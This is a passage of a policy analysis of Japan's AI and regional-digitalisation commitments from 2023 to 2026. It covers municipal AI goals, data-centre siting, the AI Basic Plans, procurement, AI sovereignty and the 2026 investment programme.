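These targets are more specific than most promises in the Basic Policy, but they are easier to meet than they look. The first does not specify how long a vehicle must run or whether it may have a safety driver, and a vehicle with a safety driver saves no labour. A prefecture can meet the second by writing a plan, even if it has no automated vehicles.

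It is hard to establish whether the government met these commitments. In its 2025 paragraph on regional transport, the cabinet promised to spread automated driving but did not report how many locations had it. The 2026 progress report on road transport does not mention automated driving, but does cover automated checks on drivers. Japanese transport companies have to check each driver's condition before and after work, and since April 2025 they have been able to use a machine for the check before work. This can spare supervisors an early start, but it does not replace drivers. By the end of 2025 the ministry had received 2,950 notifications of this practice from trucking, 305 from buses and 51 from taxis.

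### Moving data centres to the electricity

Watt-Bit Collaboration is the government's name for planning electricity and telecommunications networks together. Data centres need a lot of power, and a new power line can take years to build. It is often easier to put the data centre where there is spare electricity and connect it to its users by optical fibre. The cabinet wanted to steer data centres towards areas with suitable power infrastructure, including those rich in low-carbon electricity, and towards places that could keep digital services running after a major disaster elsewhere in the country.

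The plan depends partly on all-photonics networks, which carry data as light over as much of the route as possible. They use less power and reduce delay, so a data centre can be further from its customers. The government would promote these networks along with optical fibre and 5G mobile coverage.

The policy's wording is weaker where it touches on law and money. The government would "promote the decentralization of data centers", but would only consider improving business conditions in the chosen areas, such as through special zones, and changing the law so that industrial sites could be developed systematically. In a separate passage, it promises to study how to develop local power grids, partly because data centres will raise demand. The cabinet set no target for the number of data centres or the share of computing capacity outside the big cities.

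Watt-Bit is at least as much an energy and industrial policy as a rural one. A data centre can bring a town tax revenue and better network connections, but it employs few people once it is running, and most of its customers will be elsewhere. A village clinic can use an AI service run from a data centre in Tokyo. If the policy works, it will ease pressure on urban power grids and make the network more resilient, but neither would be evidence that rural areas are using more AI.

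### What the 100 per cent goal counts

For rural areas, the English version of the 2025 policy sets a separate goal "for 100% of municipalities to make efforts to solve regional issues" by using AI and digital technologies. These issues include maintaining local living conditions and adding value to the local economy. This ten-year goal comes from the cabinet's basic concept for Regional Revitalization 2.0 (2025), which ministers adopted on the same day as the policy.

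The Japanese original of the 2025 policy sets an even weaker goal than the translation. It aims for all municipalities to have efforts under way to solve local problems, "also" using AI, digital tools and the like. The government's summary of the draft concept (2025), from ten days earlier, refers more directly to municipalities that use AI or digital tools to solve local problems. Under all of these versions, a municipality could qualify without any AI, probably with just an online form for reporting potholes.

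The cabinet had already set a similar goal in the December 2023 version of its Digital Garden City strategy, the previous regional programme. It aimed for 1,500 local governments to be working on digital adoption by fiscal 2027. That was more than four-fifths of Japan's local governments, which number just under 1,800 including prefectures. The new goal covers all of them, mentions AI, and has a target date of about 2035.

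The percentage is based on the number of municipalities, so a city of a million people counts the same as a village of 500. A town that tries a chatbot and gives it up could count as much as one that reorganises its bus service around AI scheduling. The percentage would not show whether residents used a service, what it cost or whether it saved staff time. A mayor who wants to help the country reach 100 per cent therefore has an incentive to pick the cheapest project available.

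Such a measure can hide how limited use is. For example, the health ministry has two municipal indicators for a system that lets care providers exchange care plans electronically. In February 2026, at least one provider was using the system in 80.6 per cent of municipalities, but at least 30 per cent of providers were using it in only 17.4 per cent. The 100 per cent goal resembles the first indicator and has no equivalent of the second.

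A goal that covers every municipality has some merit, because the smallest have very few staff and the government might otherwise work only with the keen ones. The regional concept also has goals that measure results, such as raising productivity per worker outside greater Tokyo to the capital's level and doubling the flow of young people to the regions. But wages, exchange rates and house prices also affect those results, so meeting these goals would not show what AI contributed. The programme would need an intermediate measure, such as the staff hours a municipality saves on a particular service, which the 100 per cent goal does not provide.

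### The strategy of December 2025 and its successor

The 2025 policy promised a comprehensive regional strategy with suitable indicators by the end of the year. The cabinet adopted one on 23 December, after Takaichi had replaced Ishiba as prime minister. The strategy (Cabinet Secretariat, 2025) incorporates the goals of Ishiba's concept by reference, including the 100 per cent goal, and repeats the call for thorough use of AI and digital technology.

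The Cabinet Secretariat's summary (2025) has three top-level indicators: growth in productivity per worker outside greater Tokyo, the share of people who expect life in their area to improve, and the number and share of young people and women who want to live outside greater Tokyo and manage to do so. None of them concerns AI. Another 44 lower-level indicators are grouped under 18 headings, one of which is green and digital transformation. The summary lists Watt-Bit as a measure for creating high-value industries.

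The central government set a goal for every municipality but did not oblige any of them to plan for it. In a notice on the day of adoption, officials reminded prefectural governors that the law only requires local authorities to *endeavour* to draw up their own strategies.

The December strategy was also a stopgap. According to a briefing by the regional strategy office, it replaced the Digital Garden City strategy more than two years before the target of 1,500 local governments fell due, and would serve as the basis for a plan with more emphasis on a "strong economy". The cabinet adopted that plan, the Regional Future Strategy, on 21 July 2026. Its section on building strong regional economies, which is about industrial clusters, takes up some 26 pages, against about six for living conditions, a balance that favours data centres and factories over local services such as village buses.

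The Cabinet Office's evaluation plan for regional revitalization covers fiscal 2025 to 2029 and schedules the full evaluation for fiscal 2030. That is about halfway through the ten years Ishiba's cabinet set for reaching the 100 per cent goal.

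## AI policy under the new law, from the 2025 text to the 2026 Basic Policy

The cabinet adopted the 2025 Basic Policy on 13 June, sixteen days after the Diet passed the AI Act. The passage headed "AI and semiconductors" begins with the Act, on the basis of which the government would promote research and use "while both promoting innovation and mitigating risks". The word "guardrails", which appeared in the AI paragraphs of 2023 and 2024, is absent. The cabinet had settled whether to legislate, at least for the time being, and most of the passage concerns what the state would build, buy and support.

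### The 2025 commitments

Among other commitments, the Cabinet of Japan again promised better data, stronger research, more computing resources and more skilled workers, and again gave no amount or date for these.

The idea that the state should be a leading user of AI was newer. The government would adopt AI early in its own work to encourage others to use it. It would control its own use through a guideline on buying and using generative AI, which a committee of officials had approved on 27 May 2025. The guideline is for government bodies, but it can also influence companies, because suppliers have to meet the buyer's conditions to win government contracts.

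The cabinet also wanted ethics and diversity to be considered from the "institutional design stage", and promised a system to prevent gender bias. Such bias can arise when a developer trains a recruitment tool on past decisions that favoured men. The cabinet did not say who would run the promised system or whether it would cover private companies.

On international rules, the government would get more organisations to join the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which AI developers report publicly on how they follow the G7 code of conduct. The English version uses the word "organizations", while the Japanese refers more narrowly to developers. Neither version gives a starting number of participants or a target, so one new participant would fulfil the commitment. The government would also promote the Friends Group, a group of countries that support the process, and have AISI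 develop safety assessments and tools.

The firmest language was about chips. In 2024 the cabinet had promised only to consider using more equity investment. It now said it would invest in the mass production of next-generation chips, an investment the Diet had made possible in April. It also wanted a complete domestic supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing through the assembly and operation of servers to "sovereign AI". The policy does not define this term, which generally means AI that a country controls and can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers.

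The passage sets one deadline, the end of fiscal 2025 (March 2026), for the government to write a strategy for making and using more robots equipped with AI and advanced chips.

### A late addition on government systems

The Cabinet's draft of 6 June already contained nearly all of this. The final text, a week later, added one AI commitment, to build the government's own AI infrastructure "through internal development". The rest of the AI passage changed only in its paragraph breaks. The drafters also moved a promise to strengthen the Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT policy, from the second sentence of the digital transformation section to the first.

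Ministries could have kept the promise in the draft by buying subscriptions to a commercial chatbot. Under the final wording, the state also has to build something, though it does not necessarily have to train a model. Officials could write their own software around a model they buy or download.

Under the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the AI Act requires, the Digital Agency would promote a shared platform called Government AI, so that all central government employees, including those in regional branches, would notice an improvement in the quality of their work. The government would also encourage managers to use AI first, which is sensible because junior staff may hesitate to use a tool that their superiors avoid. The plan names a ministry responsible for each measure, but its section on government use gives no dates, only the word "promptly".

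Businesses complained mainly about how the government buys software. In comments on a revision of the plan, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2026) argued that excessive specifications and demands for a track record shut out startups and good domestic cloud services. Ministries also tend to buy products outright within a single budget year, which works poorly for subscription services. The association wanted officials to start with small trials, base part of the payment on results and have more freedom to award contracts without open bidding. That freedom would help new firms but also make favouritism easier.

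In the 2026 Basic Policy, the cabinet partly addressed this complaint. It called for improvement plans so that startups would reach 3 per cent of government procurement sooner, and for larger, longer-term purchases from them. Buying more from startups still conflicts somewhat with the aim of developing systems inside the Digital Agency, since startups cannot sell the agency a system it builds itself.

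### The first AI Basic Plan

The Takaichi cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan's stated goal is for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government acknowledged that people in Japan did not yet use AI actively in daily life or at work. It also acknowledged that investment lagged behind even some smaller economies and that the gap was growing each year.

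The government's answer was to promote adoption first. It reasoned that if hospitals, factories and public offices adopted AI, they would collect data and find problems that existing products did not solve, and Japanese developers could then build something better. The government hoped to use Japan's good industrial and medical data and its reputation for reliability, instead of trying to match American spending on general models. This strategy is plausible for specialised products, but it depends on the data reaching Japanese developers. A hospital that adopts a foreign service may do more to improve the foreign company's product than a Japanese one.

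The plan covers risk in more detail than any of the three Basic Policies. The government listed technical failures such as invented answers, social harms such as discrimination and excessive dependence on AI, and threats to national security such as cyberattacks. It said these risks should be dealt with for a practical reason, because public anxiety discourages people from trying AI. This gives officials a good reason to address visible faults, but less reason to work on dangers the public has not noticed.

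The plan made two of the 2025 commitments more specific. On safety assessment, the government promised to develop platforms and test environments for objectively judging the performance and trustworthiness of AI, with the Cabinet Office in charge. On data, the government had promised in the 2025 policy an early decision on a bill to amend the personal information law. The plan explained part of the purpose by saying that the government would examine when AI developers need people's consent to use their data for work that counts as producing statistics.

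By June 2026 the government was planning how to carry out the amendment if the Diet passed it. According to the draft revision of the plan, as quoted by JANE, the bill would remove the need for consent when personal data are given to third parties solely for AI development of this kind. It would also introduce financial penalties for breaking the accompanying rules. JANE objected that the scope of both the exemption and the penalties was unclear, and feared that companies would hold back as a result. The study group behind the AI Act had made much the same argument against penalties. The government was nevertheless ready to combine looser rules on personal data with financial penalties, so it did not prefer voluntary compliance in every law that affects AI.

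### From sovereign AI to AI sovereignty

In the December plan, the government wanted to strengthen Japan's "autonomous capacity to research, develop, and operate AI", from data centres to models and applications. It gave state sovereignty, security, and Japanese culture and customs as reasons. It also had an economic reason, the "digital deficit", which is the amount by which Japan's payments for foreign digital services exceed what it earns from selling its own. The day before the cabinet adopted the plan, Dataconomy's *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025) described a five-year programme, starting in fiscal 2026, for Japanese foundation models, the large general models that companies build other products on.

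The vocabulary changed in May 2026, when the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) called for a shift "From 'Sovereign AI' to 'AI Sovereignty'". Two months later, the cabinet adopted a revised AI Basic Plan that aims for an open form of AI sovereignty, which MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) describes as avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries.

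Sovereign AI is mainly about where a system comes from and who controls it, while AI sovereignty, as the cabinet now uses the term, is closer to a buyer's freedom to change supplier. A ministry that could switch quickly between an American, a French and a Japanese model might have AI sovereignty without a fully domestic system, but one that could switch only among three American models would have neither sovereign AI nor AI sovereignty.

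The new aim is more realistic for a country that admits it is behind on investment. It also makes it easier for officials to justify buying foreign AI as consistent with policy. The cabinet still supports domestic development, and its investment priorities include computing, chips and specialised AI models, but success no longer requires a wholly Japanese supply chain.

### A revision after six months

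The government published the draft of the revised plan on 19 June 2026, six months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early review to rapid advances in the technology. The draft highlighted the growing danger of cyberattacks that use AI, and officials had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to counter misuse.

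This cooperation is especially important for AISI because it can test a commercial model only if the developer agrees. If the developers of the most capable models are foreign, Japan depends on them for early knowledge of dangers as well as for the technology, even if it can change suppliers more freely.

The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July. According to MLex, it calls for faster deployment of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and for institutional, technical and organisational measures to make AI more reliable. The revised plan kept the first plan's four-part structure, including a section on leading AI governance, but had a new subtitle, "Japan AX, Stronger and More Prosperous". AX stands for AI transformation, the reorganisation of work and services around AI.

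BSA (2026), an association of large business software companies, welcomed the decision to base AX on "trustworthy AI". Its members sell AI to businesses and benefit from wider adoption, so its approval is weak evidence that the safety measures are adequate. Its comments are dated 10 July, four days before the cabinet's decision, so there was little time to make changes in response.

### The 2026 Basic Policy puts investment first

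The cabinet adopted the 2026 Basic Policy on 21 July, about a month later than in the previous three years. It was the first under Takaichi, and its main promise, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Economic, Fiscal Policy Guidelines for Strong Growth* (2026), was a strong economy built on more public and private investment in strategic areas. Hoshino (2026), in *Key Points of the 2026 Honebuto*, compared the draft with the 2025 edition. The four-chapter structure was the same, but the second chapter now opened with investment instead of wages and regional revitalisation.

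The government's argument starts from slow growth. In the Government of Japan's slides on the policy, the minister for economic and fiscal policy put Japan's potential growth rate, the pace the economy can sustain, at 0.4 per cent in 2025, compared with 2.3 per cent for the United States and 0.6 per cent for Germany. The minister blamed years of deflation, in which companies became used to flat prices and wages and stopped investing at home. The government argued that other major economies were now giving industry large, multi-year support and that Japan would have to do the same. If the state committed money early and predictably, it argued, companies could plan and would invest too.

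The Government of Japan's *Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform 2026* (2026) puts AI and semiconductors first in a list of 17 strategic fields. In the 2023 policy, AI was the last topic in a subsection on digital services. The 2026 policy describes AX (AI transformation) as an accelerator of growth in all industries, to be built around physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. It also says that Japan has entered an era of rebuilding society, industry and education on the assumption that AI exists.

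The 17 fields have investment roadmaps for 62 products and technologies. The first is physical AI, "especially AI robots". Others include chips for such machines, AI specialised for a particular industry, data platforms, data centres, and secure AI and digital systems for central and local government. The robot strategy promised in 2025 was narrower than the physical AI roadmap. The cabinet mentioned the roadmaps in this passage but not the strategy, so the policy does not show whether officials finished the strategy by March 2026.

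The Government of Japan's one-page summary projects more than 370 trillion yen of cumulative public and private investment by fiscal 2040, or about $2.3 trillion according to Reuters' *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040* (2026). The total includes companies' own spending and covers 17 fields, among them shipbuilding, food technology and entertainment, so only part of it is public money for AI. The cabinet also raised its target for all domestic investment in fiscal 2040 from 200 trillion to 250 trillion yen a year, adopting a goal set by Keidanren, the main business federation. If the 370 trillion yen covers the 14 years from fiscal 2027, it averages about 26 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of that target.

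The new budget rules may matter more than the totals. Ministries can request money under a "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment framework without the usual ceiling, and multi-year plans will be standard. The government will drop a rule that generally limited budget measures to three years. It will also restrict supplementary budgets, which provided much of the earlier money for AI computing and chips, to urgent needs. Inclusion in the Basic Policy used to help a ministry compete for money under a ceiling, but for projects in the strategic fields it can now help exempt the request from the ceiling. This benefits AI projects, but it also gives officials a reason to describe ordinary projects as AI.

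### What happened to the earlier commitments

The table compares the main commitments of 2023 to 2025 with the 2026 text. For international work, safety and ethics, it uses the 2026 passage on AX and digital transformation, which is the closest equivalent of the earlier "AI and semiconductors" passage.

| Earlier commitment | 2026 Basic Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources and data (2023 to 2025) | Part of the investment roadmaps, with multi-year money | Enlarged |
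| Planned support for AI and chips over several years (2024) | Investment framework with no ceiling on requests | Enlarged |
| Government as a leading user of AI (2025) | Secure systems for central and local government among the 62 priorities | Enlarged |
| Robot strategy (2025) | Roadmap for physical AI | Widened |
| Labour-saving plans for 12 sectors (2025) | To be carried out and expanded | Kept |
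| Sovereign AI (2025) | Open AI sovereignty | Reworded |
| Examining regulatory frameworks as guardrails (2024) | Fundamental review of AI laws and guidelines | Reworded |
| Hiroshima AI Process (2023 to 2025) and AISI (2024, 2025) | A larger organisation for AI law, technology and international cooperation | Less specific |
| Ethics and prevention of gender bias (2025) | General references to trustworthy AI and risk management | Dropped from the passage |

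In 2024 the cabinet wanted to examine what rules might be needed to protect against harm. In 2026 it planned a "proactive and fundamental" review of laws and guidelines on the development and use of AI, with the government's regulatory reform council among the bodies involved. The draft of the revised AI Basic Plan, as quoted by JANE, says the purpose of a similar review is to promote AX throughout society. The review could still produce stricter rules, but its purpose and the choice of reviewers suggest the government is mostly looking for obstacles to remove.

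The 2026 Basic Policy gives less space to safety than the 2025 text did. The cabinet said it would strengthen AI development and use "under appropriate management of risks", and promised to drastically expand the organisation that deals with AI law, technology and international cooperation. The passage does not name AISI or the Hiroshima process. The expansion could mean more staff for AISI, the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters, or both.

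The short passage on safety does not prove that safety has lost importance, since the cabinet explained that it was leaving individual measures to the roadmaps and other plans this time, and the revised AI Basic Plan has a section on governance. But the new money is in the roadmaps, and the list of 62 products and technologies includes cybersecurity for the age of AI but not the evaluation of AI models for safety. The market for finding out whether a model is dangerous is much smaller than the market for protection against hackers, so an investment programme built around products is likely to underfund safety evaluation unless the government pays for it separately.

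### Doubts about the investment programme

The economist Nagahama Toshihiro supports neither unconditional spending nor a return to austerity. Nagahama (2026), in *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy of 21 July 2026*, warned against funding without clear discipline or an exit strategy, citing the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed investor in exports of Japanese culture that built up large losses. Nagahama pointed to support programmes in the United States, Britain and France as models of how to set strict performance targets and conditions for companies to return public money.

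The cabinet included some safeguards. The council in charge of the growth strategy will regularly review who is doing what and by when, and the government will manage the 17 fields as a portfolio, adjusting its support as circumstances change. Total spending must also be compatible with a falling ratio of public debt to GDP, which limits the overall amount but does not stop a bad project. The passage on the portfolio does not specify when support for a field would end.

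Conditions for repayment would be fairly easy to write for a chip factory, because the government can check whether it reaches the agreed output. They would be much harder for AX, which ranges from robots to a regional company's first AI software. Before paying for an AX project, the government would have to decide what improvement it expected and measure the starting point.
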